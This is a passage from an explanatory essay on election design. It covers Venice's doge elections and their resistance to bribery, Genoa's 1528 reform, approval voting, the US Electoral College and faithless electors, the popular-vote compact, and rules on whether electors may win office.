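In the model, candidates also have a reason to build broad support. Suppose a successful doge divides a fixed reward among his supporters. Under simple majority voting, a supporter's expected share is largest in a faction with just over half the votes, so members of a winning faction would want to keep others out. Under the Venetian rules, the expected share is largest in a faction of 357 out of 480 voters, about three-quarters.

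### What an attacker has to buy

Mowbray and Gollmann measure a method's resilience by the share of a large electorate that an attacker must corrupt to have a given chance of installing a particular candidate. They assume the worst case for the attacker, in which all other voters oppose that candidate. The table compares the Venetian method with a simple majority vote and with drawing one ballot at random, the method that Gibbard's theorem singles out.

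| Attacker's chance of success | Simple majority | One ballot at random | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | just over 50% | 10% | 23% |
| 25% | just over 50% | 25% | 35% |
| 50% | just over 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | just over 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | just over 50% | 90% | 77% |

An attacker who has corrupted 55% of the voters is certain to win a majority vote but wins only about 58% of the time under Venice's method. But an attacker who has corrupted 23% wins one time in ten under Venice's method and would never win a majority vote. Venice's method therefore suits a designer who fears that someone may corrupt most of the voters, while a majority vote is better for one who thinks that impossible and wants to give smaller attackers no chance.

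These figures assume that the attacker pays before the first draw. Once the election was under way, buying seven of the nine men in the third round would be enough, provided the buyer had 43 reliable friends for them and the later committees to choose, and buying three would be enough to block. Repeated lots therefore protect best if outsiders cannot reach the committees between rounds, and committees this small are easy to isolate. In the chronicle, the first thirty men stayed in a room in the palace while everyone else left.

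The easiest target may have been the draw itself. According to Mowbray and Gollmann, a nobleman drew the lots until 1328, when the job passed to a boy called the *balotino*. He was the first boy whom the youngest member of the inner council saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Since everybody knew the time and place, a faction could have trained a boy to favour it and released him at the right moment. (The chronicle has an eleven-year-old drawing the balls in 1268, so the change of 1328 may have concerned only the way of choosing the boy.)

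Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that several noblemen should have chosen the meeting place at the last minute, and that voters should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased. For modern uses, they recommend combining random numbers from several sources, because the result is random as long as one source is. The IETF does this by stringing together the results of four lotteries.

### Why ten rounds?

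Two rounds, one by lot and one by vote, would have kept the final committee unpredictable while taking account of the voters' opinions. The additional rounds help the minority, but each pair helps less than the one before. With a minority of 144 out of 480, the model gives it these chances if the election stops early and the committee then sitting chooses the doge by majority:

| Who chooses the doge | Minority's chance |
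|---|---|
| the first 30 | 1.0% |
| the 40 | 9.7% |
| the 25 | 15.1% |
| the 45 | 17.5% |
| the 41, as in Venice | 18.5% |

Another two rounds would have made hardly any difference.

Mowbray and Gollmann also simulated an election without factions. Each voter had a random list of ten preferred candidates, and each committee elected the people whose lists were most like its members' own. In 10,000 runs with the same lists, where only the lots varied, one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 times. Three sets of lists gave the same pattern. Going from six rounds to eight improved the favourites' chances considerably, and further rounds again changed little. So extra rounds help a united minority against a united majority, but help the front-runner when opinion is scattered. The second finding is only suggestive, because the simulated voters never bargain or mislead each other, as real Venetians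 surely did.

Mowbray and Gollmann offer a simpler version with seven rounds. Nine voters are chosen by lot, and they elect 45 people, each of whom needs approval from seven of the nine. Nine of those 45 are chosen by lot to elect the next 45 in the same way, and the third group of 45 elects the leader. Whatever the size of the factions, the chance of winning differs from that in the original system by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

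Something else must explain why Venice kept the longer version. There was a practical reason for the first two rounds. It is hard to mix 480 balls in an urn and easy to mix thirty, so a second draw made the choice of nine more random. For the other rounds, Mowbray and Gollmann suspect "security theatre", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for public displays of protection that do not increase security. The term is usually an insult, but they think the display was useful because the long ritual let the nobles show one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner, and it reassured the city's trading partners.

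This is a guess, but the model gives it some support. When one faction had seven of the first nine men, the remaining eight rounds could change nothing unless somebody switched sides. With a minority of 144, one faction would have seven of the nine in nearly half of all elections. The extra rounds then gave the losers time to negotiate, which may have been more useful than a quicker result.

### One lottery and a high quota

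Molinari separates two ingredients that the Venetian rules combine, the lot and the high quota. In her model, an assembly of n members contains a minority faction of m. The lot picks c electors, and a candidate needs t of their votes, which is more than half. If neither faction has t votes, the electors negotiate, and a faction with x electors gets its way with probability x/c. The minority's chance of winning is then

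w = Σ pₓ · x/c (for x from c − t + 1 to t − 1) + Σ pₓ (for x from t to c),

where pₓ is the chance that the lot gives it x electors.

In the society of 20, the faction of eight wins more often as the quota rises. With five electors drawn by lot, it wins 29.6% of the time with a quota of three, 36.0% with a quota of four, and 40%, exactly its share of the members, if the vote has to be unanimous. Molinari proves that a higher quota never lowers a minority's chance of winning, and that this chance never exceeds the minority's share of the assembly.

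The proof compares the two kinds of committee that a change of quota affects. When the quota rises from t to t + 1, a minority with exactly t electors no longer wins outright and has to negotiate, which lowers its chance of winning by (c − t)/c. A minority with exactly c − t electors, which used to have no chance, can now negotiate, and its chance rises by the same amount. The minority gains overall because it is more likely to draw c − t electors than t. In the society of 20, going from three votes to four raises the minority's chance by 2/5 of the difference between p₂ and p₃, or 6.4 percentage points.

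The result depends on how negotiations end. A higher quota makes outright capture rarer, so the minority's gain comes entirely from bargaining, and much of that gain disappears if the larger side can wait until the smaller one gives up. Assuming proportional bargaining therefore favors minorities. Mowbray and Gollmann make a similar assumption.

The size of the committee has a less regular effect. With a single elector picked by lot, each faction's chance of winning equals its share. A very small minority does worse with a larger committee, since it may have too few members to affect the result even with a lucky draw. For a minority close to half, a larger committee in Molinari's simulations reduces its chance under simple majority but can raise it under a quota of 80%.

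Choosing electors by lot also makes bribery less rewarding. If a whole assembly votes directly with an 80% quota, a minority with exactly 20% of the members has no influence, because the other side can meet the quota without it. With one more member, the minority can block the other side and, in the model, wins about a fifth of the time, so bribing a few voters can be very valuable. When the electors are chosen by lot, each extra supporter raises the minority's chance of winning only a little.

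### Genoa's attempt at balance

Venice's rival Genoa also combined lots with elections, and did much worse. In 1528, after a revolt, it rewrote its constitution to end the long feud between its old ruling families and those that had risen later. The reformers abolished the distinction and sorted all the nobles into 28 clans, called *alberghi*, with equal shares of the seats. *Much ado about nothing* (Molinari, 2023) uses the actual register of nobles to test the effects of this reform.

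Each year, a Great Council of 400 was chosen by lot, with 14 or 15 members from each clan. A complicated nomination process, in which two committees each needed a two-thirds majority, produced four candidates for doge. The council then elected one of them by simple majority for a two-year term. In the register of April 1528, 47% of those listed were old nobles and 53% were new nobles.

Molinari estimates that if everyone had voted with their own side, the new nobles would have had a majority in the council at least 95% of the time. Ordinary software can't compute the exact figure, so she pools the clans in two ways to get lower and upper estimates. The new nobles would also almost certainly have controlled the election of the doge. In about 91% of cases or more, they would have held all eight seats on the board of governors, who ruled with the doge.

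With 400 council seats drawn from about 2,000 nobles, a small majority among the nobles nearly always becomes a majority in the council. Venice's draw of nine left much more to chance. In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, a faction with 47% of the voters gets its candidate elected about 45% of the time.

The clans slightly worsened the bias toward new nobles, though they were supposed to produce balance. Five clans contained only new nobles, and the grandest old families belonged to the biggest clans, which had no more seats than the small ones. The Spinola clan had 227 nobles and the Cicala clan 61, yet each got 14 or 15 seats. If the lot had ignored clans, the new nobles would have had their majority 91% of the time.

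For decisions that needed two-thirds of the council, neither side could act alone, so they had to compromise. But the council's main job was to fill offices, and it did that by simple majority.

Molinari points out that any two-party vote can exclude 49.9% of the voters. Modern parties can hope to win people over before the next election, but in Genoa allegiance followed family ties, so the old nobles could expect to lose for generations. The Genoese soon went back to sharing offices equally under an unwritten rule that the dogeship would alternate between the two groups, and trouble followed when they ignored it. In 1547 they reduced the use of lots, which caused new tensions. In 1576 they abolished the system of clans, and the voting rules that replaced it lasted until 1797.

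### Approving candidates one at a time

Venice's election rounds used approval voting. Each committee member approved or disapproved of every candidate, with no limit on the number of approvals. If too few candidates reached the threshold, the committee voted again.

Under the rules of 1268, the committee voted on candidates one at a time, which encourages strategic voting. If an elector's favourite comes up after a candidate he finds merely acceptable, approving the acceptable one might settle the election before the favourite's turn, so the elector has a reason to reject the acceptable one. Venice later began voting on all the candidates at once, but historians have not fixed the date of the change.

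Lines (1986), in *Approval voting and strategy analysis*, calls this simultaneous version the only sincere system for electing a single winner. Sincere here means only that electors never need to approve a candidate while rejecting one they like better. The method is still open to strategic voting, as Gibbard's theorem implies. An elector who likes a, then b, then c can sincerely approve a alone or both a and b, and the better choice depends on whether a's main rival is b or c.

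The best-known accusation of strategic voting concerns Francesco Foscari, an outsider who became doge in 1423. The favourite had been the admiral Pietro Loredan. Foscari received 17 approvals from the forty-one electors in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth, one more than he needed. His critics claimed that in the early ballots his supporters backed a candidate nobody wanted, tempting others to approve Foscari as an alternative, and then suddenly switched to him.

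Mowbray and Gollmann speculate that Loredan might have won if the committee had voted on all the candidates at once. But the trick as described depends on repeated ballots, which let a faction hide its strength and then reveal it. Voting on everyone at once would not have prevented that if the committee still voted again whenever nobody reached 25 votes.

The trick may not have happened. *The Likeness of Venice. A Life of Doge Francesco Foscari 1373-1457*, a review of Dennis Romano's biography in Reviews in History, notes that the election soon became controversial. Romano and the earlier historian Hans Baron trace the controversy largely to quarrels later in Foscari's career. Foscari ruled for 34 years, longer than any other doge elected under these rules, and was forced to abdicate in 1457, so he had plenty of time to make enemies who would tell such a story. The ballot totals are consistent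 with the accusation, but also with nine electors deciding that Foscari was the best man who could win.

### Did the protocol keep Venice stable?

Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, argue that the final quota, which matches a theorem about 64% majorities, contributed to centuries of political stability. Mowbray and Gollmann, and also Molinari, more cautiously suggest that giving minorities a chance contributed to that stability. The protocol filled the office for more than five centuries without an unresolved deadlock.

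The protocol did not spread the office widely. The 75 doges elected under it shared only 44 surnames, and 70 of them came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297, the year Venice largely closed its membership. Nearly a quarter of those families had died out by 1400. The roughly 300 families that joined the council later produced the other five doges, although they had less time to compete. More than a third of the 75 came from thirteen of the city's founding families. The minorities that benefited from the protocol were factions within a small elite. Keeping the peace among them may have mattered most, since they had the means to start a civil war, but it is a narrower achievement than fair access to the office.

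The protocol also gets little credit for preventing dynasties. Seven of the 43 doges before 1268 came from their predecessor's family, compared with two of the 75 afterwards, but Mowbray and Gollmann attribute the change to the eleventh-century abolition of the doge's right to appoint a co-regent. No doge between that abolition and 1268 came from his predecessor's family either.

Losing an election may have mattered less in Venice. The doge paid state expenses out of his own pocket, and strict laws kept him from profiting from the office. He was also usually old. Doges elected under the 1268 rules served 6.85 years on average, compared with 11.35 for earlier doges, so a losing faction seldom had to wait long for another chance. *Long Live the King?* models this as an informal term limit, which has the advantage that a ruler cannot repeal it. In the model, voters choose a ruler for life partly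 based on how long they expect him to live.

Venice's harmony is partly a legend. Reviews in History recounts that historians have long questioned the "myth of Venice", in which its nobles put the state before their families.

The comparison with Genoa is probably the best evidence for the protocol. Under Genoa's rules of 1528, a faction with nearly half the nobles had almost no chance of power, and unrest continued until the city changed the rules. But Genoa's factions had fought each other for centuries under quite different rules. In her paper on Venice, Molinari says Genoa's stronger clans made cooperation harder, and warns that when factions are this hostile, rules that keep forcing them to bargain can cause a civil war.

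## Electors who act for a wider public

When electors act for a larger public, the designer has to decide how closely they must follow its wishes. Free electors use their own judgment. Venice's forty-one electors were free in this sense, because nobody outside the room could tell them how to vote. Pledged electors have promised to vote for a particular candidate, but they risk only their reputation if they break the promise. Bound electors who break such a promise are penalized or lose their vote.

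Free electors can pool what they know, as in the jury theorem, and can react to news that arrives after the public has voted. But the public cannot be sure how they will vote, and electors who meet once and disband do not face re-election. Binding electors solves this problem and gives people little reason to bribe them, but a clerk could do a bound elector's job. Pledges work like binding in most years and let electors break them in an emergency. The risk is that an elector will treat a result he dislikes as an emergency.

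Two early American states, Maryland (1776) and Kentucky (1792), wrote into their constitutions that electors should use their own judgment. Voters chose electors, who then chose the state senators and, in Kentucky, the governor as well. According to *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruling that lets states bind presidential electors, both states made each elector swear to choose the people they thought best qualified "in their judgment and conscience". The US Constitution, written between the two, contains no such oath and no rule on how electors should decide.

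### Hamilton's case for a temporary body

The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 struggled to agree on a way to choose presidents. In the last days of the convention a committee proposed electors, and two days later the delegates accepted the proposal with a few changes. Each state appoints as many electors as it has senators and representatives in Congress, by whatever method its legislature chooses.

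Alexander Hamilton, writing as Publius, defended this plan in *The Federalist 68* in March 1788. He wanted the people to have a say, but he wanted the final choice made by a small number of well-informed people who could deliberate calmly. He worried most about corruption, especially by a foreign power trying to install "a creature of their own" as president.

Hamilton's first safeguard was that the electors would be a temporary body. They would exist only for this one decision, so nobody could tamper with them in advance, as someone might with a legislature. Each state's electors would also meet separately in their own state, which would keep tempers cooler and make it hard to draw them all into a plot at short notice. No senator, representative or holder of a federal "place of trust or profit" could be an elector, since such people might be too devoted to the sitting president. Hamilton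 added that a president who depended on Congress for re-election would be tempted to please Congress instead of doing his duty.

The first safeguard serves some of the same purpose as drawing lots did in Venice. The plan was weaker if nobody won a majority of the electors, because the House of Representatives would then choose among the top five candidates. The House is the kind of standing body that Hamilton thought easy to tamper with, and a president who expected no candidate to win a majority would have good reason to court it.

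### How parties took over

Hamilton's plan depended on voters picking electors for their wisdom. But a voter who already prefers one presidential candidate does better with an elector who has promised to support that candidate than with a wiser one who might not. People who wanted to be electors therefore gained votes by declaring which candidate they would support, and they were doing so by 1796, the first contested election.

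Pennsylvania's voters that year narrowly chose the electors who supported Thomas Jefferson, but the governor included two men from the rival Federalist party in the state's delegation. One of them, Samuel Miles, voted for Jefferson, as the state's voters had wanted, instead of his own party's candidate. An angry Federalist wrote in a newspaper that he had chosen Miles "to act, not to think".

Parties also had a reason to make each state vote as a block. Suppose a state has ten electors and one party has 60% of its voters. That party leads by two electors if the state divides them in proportion, but by ten if the winner takes all. So the party in charge of the state does better under winner-take-all, whatever other states do. Today 48 states use it. Maine and Nebraska give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district, which is why Maine's four electors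 split three to one in 2016.

Each party now nominates its own slate of electors in each state, and the state appoints the slate of the candidate who wins there. According to the National Archives' *About the Electors*, parties often choose electors to reward them for years of loyal service.

Hamilton's three safeguards are still law. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *The Electoral College* (2026), the next electors will meet on 19 December 2028, each group in its own state. Federal office-holders are still barred from serving, although the National Archives warns state officials that nobody has settled whether the bar covers every federal employee. But the people who pick the slates belong to parties, which are permanent organisations, and they pick for loyalty. When a president runs again, his party's slate consists of the people Hamilton wanted to exclude, those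 too devoted to the president in office.

### The tie of 1800

Under the original rules, each elector cast two equal votes for president. The person with the most votes became president if a majority of the electors had named him, and the runner-up became vice-president. At least one of an elector's two votes had to go to someone from another state. Electors might otherwise have given both votes to local favourites, and the rule meant that a nationally respected figure could win by collecting second votes everywhere.

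Giving each elector two equal votes did not suit parties, because a party wants its two candidates to finish first and second, in that order. If all its electors vote for both, the two tie, but if too many leave out the second candidate, the other party's leader takes second place. This happened in 1796, when the Federalist John Adams became president with 71 votes and Jefferson, the leader of the opposing party, became vice-president with 68, ahead of Adams's running mate, Thomas Pinckney, who had 59.

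In 1800 there were 138 electors, so a majority was 70. Jefferson's Republicans, who wanted him as president and Aaron Burr as vice-president, had 73 electors. All 73 voted for both men, who therefore tied. The Federalists avoided a tie by having one of their electors vote for John Jay instead of Pinckney, which left Adams with 65 votes and Pinckney with 64.

Up to seven Republican electors could have withheld their votes from Burr, and he would still have finished second, ahead of Adams. But the electors voted on the same day in sixteen states, so none of them could check whether someone elsewhere had already done this. Hamilton had recommended keeping electors apart to guard against plots, and their separation also made this harmless coordination harder.

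Nagel (2006), in *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting*, argues that the tie came more from a conflict built into the rules than from a miscalculation. Giving each elector two equal votes is a variant of approval voting, which Venice used, and under it two candidates who appeal to the same voters are both allies and rivals. If Burr's friends had dropped Jefferson while Jefferson's friends voted for both, Burr would have become president. If both camps had dropped the other's candidate and the 73 electors had split 40 to 33, Adams would have led with 65. Nagel compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. He finds that between two equally strong candidates, the advantage goes to the "less cooperative and more treacherous" one.

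The tie sent the decision to the House, where each state had one vote and a candidate needed nine of the sixteen. The outgoing House had a Federalist majority, so Jefferson's opponents had a large say in which Republican won. Voting began on 11 February 1801. Eight states supported Jefferson and six supported Burr, according to Tufts University's *1801 President of the United States, House of Representatives, Ballot 36* (2012). The Maryland and Vermont delegations split evenly, so their votes counted for neither man.

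The deadlock lasted 35 ballots. Hamilton, who hated Burr, advised Federalists that Jefferson was the safer choice, according to the National Archives' *Tally of Electoral Votes for the 1800 Presidential Election*. The deadlock ended after James Bayard, Delaware's only representative, let it be known that he would give way. On the 36th ballot, on 17 February, the Federalists from Maryland and Vermont left their ballots blank, so the Republicans in those delegations carried both states for Jefferson. He won by ten states to four. Delaware and South Carolina cast blanks, and no state switched from Burr to Jefferson.

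Under the Twelfth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1804, each elector casts one vote for president and a separate one for vice-president. Electors can therefore support both of their party's candidates without making them compete for the same office, and a party with 73 of 138 electors wins both offices. The House still chooses if nobody has a majority, but from the top three candidates instead of the top five. A tie between opposing candidates is still possible, since 538 electors can split 269 to 269.

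The amendment kept the rule that an elector may not vote for a president and a vice-president who both live in the elector's own state. In 2000 George W. Bush, the governor of Texas, chose Dick Cheney as his running mate. Cheney had also been living in Texas, but moved his voter registration to Wyoming shortly before he was chosen. They won with 271 electors, 32 of them from Texas. If Cheney had remained a Texas resident, those 32 could not have voted for both men, and one would have fallen short of the 270 votes he needed.

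### Faithless electors

A faithless elector is one who breaks a pledge. The U.S. Supreme Court cites about 180 faithless votes for president or vice-president out of more than 23,000. More than a third of these date from 1872, when the Democratic nominee, Horace Greeley, died just after election day and his electors had to find someone else to vote for. The rest make up about half of one percent of the total. Ballotpedia's *What are faithless electors in the Electoral College?* (2024) lists only one elector, in 1796, who voted for the opposing party's nominee.

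In 2016 three Washington State electors, pledged to Hillary Clinton, voted for Colin Powell, a Republican former secretary of state. They hoped that Republican electors would also desert Donald Trump, deny him a majority and so send the election to the House. Trump had won 306 electors, so 37 of them would have had to defect, but only two did. Five Democrats, including these three, also broke their pledges, which made seven faithless electors, the most in a century.

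Washington fined its three rebels $1,000 each, and they sued. They argued that an "elector" who votes "by ballot" must be free to choose, as Hamilton had expected. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in a case from Colorado, but in July 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the states. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that a state's power to appoint electors includes the power to set conditions, such as living in the state. A state can therefore require electors to make a promise and penalize those who break it. She added that a person who votes on someone else's instructions is still voting, and that even if the framers expected electors to use their judgment, they never wrote that into the Constitution, while electors had been following their parties since 1796. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but reasoned that the Constitution doesn't address the matter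 and so leaves the power with the states.

The ruling allows states to bind their electors but does not require it, so the rules still differ between states. Protect Democracy United's *Ensuring a Civic Duty* (2026), a leaflet by an advocacy group, counts 24 states and the District of Columbia that automatically replace a faithless elector. Another 13 states forbid faithless votes but do not replace the elector, and 13 have no law on the subject.

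Replacing electors who try to break their pledge works better than fining them. The Uniform Law Commission (2026), which drafts model laws for states to adopt, told Maryland legislators that a fine may not deter an elector who is determined or under pressure. Under its model law, which 13 jurisdictions have adopted, an elector who tries to break the pledge is treated as having resigned, and a substitute votes instead. Washington has replaced its fine with a similar rule.

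Faithless votes have never changed who became president, but they could in a close election. In 2000, two defections among Bush's 271 electors would have left him without a majority. Electors' discretion matters most in close elections, which is also when the public is least likely to accept its use.

The best argument for leaving electors some discretion is that a candidate may die before they vote. California and Indiana release their electors from the pledge if this happens. The Court expected other states to do the same, and left open whether a state could hold electors to a dead candidate. A written exception for death seems better than general freedom, because it covers this case without letting electors break the pledge for other reasons.

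A designer who wants electors to use their own judgment should probably not let the public elect them once the candidates are known. The American experience suggests that voters will then demand pledges, whatever the constitution's framers intended. Electors who are chosen by lot or hold their seats by rank don't face this demand.

### How a minority of voters can win

When electors simply pass on the public's votes, the result depends on how the system adds them up. Suppose 25 voters live in five districts of five. Each district chooses an elector by majority, and the five electors choose the winner by majority. A candidate can win with three votes in each of three districts, or nine of the 25. The loser then has 16 votes, two in each of those three districts and all ten in the other two.

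With m districts of n voters each, both odd numbers, the smallest winning share is

((m + 1)/2 · (n + 1)/2) / mn = ¼ · (1 + 1/m) · (1 + 1/n).

| Districts × voters in each | Fewest votes that can win | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4 of 9 | 44.4% |
| 5 × 5 | 9 of 25 | 36.0% |
| 11 × 11 | 36 of 121 | 29.8% |
| 101 × 101 | 2,601 of 10,201 | 25.5% |

With many large districts, the smallest share of votes that can win approaches a quarter, because the winner needs just over half the votes in just over half the districts. Each further layer halves that limit. If 125 voters choose 25 delegates, who choose five electors, who choose the winner, 27 votes can be enough.

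In the United States the limit is lower than a quarter, because every state gets two electors for its senators regardless of population. Wyoming has about one elector for every 190,000 people, and California about one for every 730,000. The imbalance is greater if the House has to choose the president, because each state has one vote there and the 26 smallest states, which form a majority, have about 18% of the population.

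These are extreme cases, and a designer also needs to know how often the less popular candidate wins. If every voter in the five-by-five example tosses a fair coin, the candidate with fewer votes wins 15.3% of the time. With many large, equal districts, the figure is 20.6%. This follows from the correlation between a candidate's lead in votes and lead in districts, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80, because two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Coin-tossing voters produce very close elections, and the figure falls as one candidate's real lead grows.

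The American record is in the same region. The Congressional Research Service lists four elections in which the electors and the popular vote disagreed:

- 1876: Rutherford Hayes beat Samuel Tilden by one elector, after a dispute over several states' returns, although Tilden had won more than half of all votes.
- 1888: Benjamin Harrison beat Grover Cleveland.
- 2000: Bush beat Al Gore, who had about half a million more votes.
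- 2016: Trump beat Clinton, who had nearly three million more.

The League of Women Voters' *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (2026) counts five elections in which the popular-vote leader did not become president. The extra case is 1824, when nobody had a majority of the electors and the House chose John Quincy Adams over Andrew Jackson, who had led in both the popular and the electoral vote. Five of the 51 elections from 1824 to 2024 is about one in ten.

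### Keeping the layer or going round it

Defenders of the Electoral College usually argue that the framers meant to give the states a role, and that voters still have a central, if indirect, part in the choice. A related argument is that districts reward broad support, because a candidate gains nothing from extra votes in a region they already win. The loser's ten wasted votes in the five-by-five example fit this argument, but the winner had no votes in two districts, so the method does not guarantee broad support. A candidate who narrowly won the twelve largest American states would have 281 electors, enough to win without the other 38 states.

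The layer also limits disputes. A doubtful count matters only in a state close enough for it to change the result, whereas in a national count every doubtful vote would matter equally. But the layer also makes it more likely that a tiny margin in one state decides the election. In 2000 the presidency depended on 537 votes in Florida, while the national margin was about a thousand times as large.

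Critics of the US Electoral College object that the candidate with the most votes can lose, and that campaigns concentrate on a few competitive states and neglect voters elsewhere. Hamilton's main answer would have been that electors add judgment. Because pledged and bound electors no longer do this, the modern defence has to rest on how the states' votes are weighted, and a country could keep that weighting without human electors.

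Abolishing the Electoral College would take a constitutional amendment, and none has advanced far in recent Congresses. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an attempt to avoid the need for one. Each member state promises to appoint the slate of electors belonging to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, even if another candidate won that state. The *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote*, as it appears in the Code of Virginia, requires only the largest national total, not a majority. If two candidates tie nationally, each member state appoints the slate of the candidate who won that state.

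The compact applies only if its member states have a majority of the electors on 20 July of an election year. No state has to give up its block vote until enough others have joined to decide the election, which deals with the reason states adopted winner-take-all. The compact also needs no new pledge, because the electors it appoints come from the winning candidate's own party.

Virginia joined the compact in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). Eighteen states and the District of Columbia are now members, with 222 electors, 48 short of the 270 needed. National Popular Vote (2026), the group that campaigns for the compact, sees a way to close the gap in 2027, because Democrats won full control of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona in the November midterms, and those states have 61 electors in total. Rakich (2026), in *PA, other states could make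 the Electoral College irrelevant*, also considers the path realistic.

However, if no other state joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania, with 19 electors, Michigan, with 15, and two of the other three. The campaign's own list of progress, National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, shows that Pennsylvania has got no further than a hearing in 2025. Opponents could also challenge the compact in court, because the Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts between states. The Supreme Court has read that requirement narrowly, but has never ruled on this compact.

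Member states can also leave. A withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next term has begun, so a state cannot back out once it has seen the result. But a legislature that expects its party to lose the national vote can repeal the law before 20 July. With all five new states the compact would have 283 electors, and it would be suspended if either Pennsylvania or Michigan left.

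## Deciding whether an elector may be chosen

American presidential electors vote for someone who is not an elector, while cardinals have for centuries chosen a fellow cardinal. A designer has four options, and an ambitious elector could try to exploit any of them.

| Rule or practice | Real case | What an ambitious elector can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electors cannot win the office | IETF Nominating Committee | Avoid serving, or do favours for people who may have a say next year |
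| Electors can win but cannot vote for themselves | Papal conclave, 1621–1945 | Withhold a vote from a rival and hope to win a later ballot |
| Electors can win and their self-votes count | Holy Roman Empire from 1356; papal conclave today | Withhold a vote from a rival, or supply the last vote they need |
| Outsiders can win but in practice never do | Papal conclave since 1378 | Court whoever appoints the electors |

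The conclave appears three times because the habit of choosing a cardinal has outlasted several changes to the rule on self-votes.

### Keeping electors out of the running

The IETF bars its office-holders from serving as electors, and bars its ten electors from taking any post their own committee fills. Under the rules that Kucherawy and colleagues edited, the bar on electors lasts for the committee's official term, about 15 months, and also covers the chair and the other non-voting members.

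The opposite bar, which stops sitting office-holders from becoming electors, matters because the committee must either keep the incumbent in each open post or find someone better. An incumbent with a vote would be judging himself or a close colleague. The separation is incomplete, because the IESG and the IAB each send the committee a sitting member whose own post is not up for review. These two cannot vote on candidates, but they can join every discussion and vote on procedure.

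Barring electors from being chosen makes any voting rule impartial, because no elector can win whatever the ballots contain. The designer can then pick a counting rule for its other merits, such as always producing a winner, which is hard to achieve fairly when the electors are also the candidates.

### What a bar costs

If the society of 20 draws five electors by lot and bars them from the presidency, it excludes the best candidate in a quarter of all draws and both of the two best in one draw out of 19. This hardly matters if several members would do the job about equally well, but matters a lot if one stands out. Nine electors are harder for a minority to capture than five, but drawing nine excludes the best candidate 45% of the time.

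A person can avoid being barred from a post if she may decline to serve as an elector. The IETF allows this at two points. The chair publishes the list of open posts with the call for volunteers, so people can choose between standing for a post and serving on the committee. Someone whose name is drawn can still refuse, because the bar applies only once the term begins.

But if people can decline, everyone who hopes for the office has a reason to do so, and the people who remain may be easier to capture. Suppose four members outside the faction of eight want to be president, and the faction has agreed on one candidate of its own. If these four and the faction's candidate all stay out of the draw, the faction has seven of the 15 people in the pool, and its chance of holding at least three of the five seats rises from 29.6% to 42.7%. The faction loses only one possible elector because it has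 agreed on a candidate, while its disorganised opponents lose one for each person who wants to be president. The odds are the same if people decline after the draw instead of before it, as long as all the hopefuls would decline.

Favours can also pass between one committee and the next, because IETF electors become eligible for posts again when the following committee makes its choices. Choosing electors by lot makes a direct exchange difficult, since each volunteer in a pool of 168 has only about a 6% chance of a seat. Barring office-holders from serving as electors also helps, because someone who owes a post to an elector cannot return the favour in the same way.

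Two routes remain, one through employers and the other through the confirming bodies. Employers are often represented on successive committees, even though individuals seldom serve repeatedly. A company with 30 of 192 volunteers, as Huawei had in 2025, would get at least one seat in more than four draws out of five. As for the confirming bodies, an elector who helps someone onto the IAB this year may stand for the IESG next year, when the IAB confirms the candidates. The IAB member could return the favour only by not objecting, which is weak help. Nothing suggests that such exchanges happen at the IETF. A designer who feared them could extend the bar by a year, but this would exclude about twice as many people at any time.

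### When an elector's own vote counts

The opposite policy has a long history. In 1356 the emperor Charles IV issued the Golden Bull, the law that governed how rulers of the Holy Roman Empire were chosen. It fixed the number of electors at seven and remained in force until 1803, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Golden Bull*. Three electors were churchmen, from Mainz, Cologne and Trier, and the other four ruled Bohemia, the Palatinate, Saxony and Brandenburg.

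Four of the seven votes made a majority. Under the English text that Fordham University publishes, if three electors vote for a fourth, his own vote has the same value as anyone else's and decides the election. Charles held one of the votes himself, as king of Bohemia.

This clause allowed an elector to win with the votes of only three of the other six (50%). If his own vote had not counted, he would have needed four (66.7%). The difference is much smaller in a larger body. The 2025 conclave had 133 electors and a quota of 89, so a cardinal who voted for himself needed 88 of the other 132 (66.7%), and one who did not needed 89 (67.4%).

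Self-votes are also decisive more often in a small body. If each of the other six electors independently had an even chance of supporting a man, exactly three would do so 31% of the time, leaving his own vote to decide the result. If each of 132 other cardinals independently supported him with equal probability, the chance that exactly 88 did so would be at most about 7%, whatever that probability was.

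The clause allowing an elector to vote for himself did have a practical advantage. Suppose three electors support a fellow elector and three support an outsider. If the fellow elector can vote for himself, he wins four to three. If he can't, he has to elect the outsider or waste his vote and leave a deadlock.

### The conclave's ban on self-votes

*An axiomatic analysis of the papal conclave* (Mackenzie, 2019) traces the history of the conclave's ban on cardinals voting for themselves, which was enforceable for more than three centuries. In 1621 Pope Gregory XV forbade such votes and ruled that a winner's own vote could not count toward the two-thirds he needed.

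Gregory also wanted votes to stay secret, which made the ban hard to enforce. His solution was a folding ballot. An elector wrote his own name at the top, his choice in the middle and a code at the bottom, then folded over and sealed the top and bottom so that only the middle was visible. The sealed names mattered only if someone received exactly the minimum number of votes.

Only a cardinal with exactly the required number of votes might owe his election to his own vote, so no other case needed checking. With the modern quota of 89, a cardinal who receives 90 votes has at least 89 from other people, even if he broke the rule by voting for himself, and one who receives 88 has lost regardless.

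The code let electors prove which paper was theirs when, after a ballot, they changed their votes to someone who had already received some. Pius X abolished these vote changes in 1904 because they caused more trouble than they saved. That left the signature with only one use, and in 1945 Pius XII introduced a simpler ballot that showed only the name of the elector's choice, so nobody could tell any longer whether a cardinal had voted for himself. Ponsatí and Zápal describe the 1945 rules as removing the ban on voting for oneself, while Mackenzie treats the ban as having become unenforceable.

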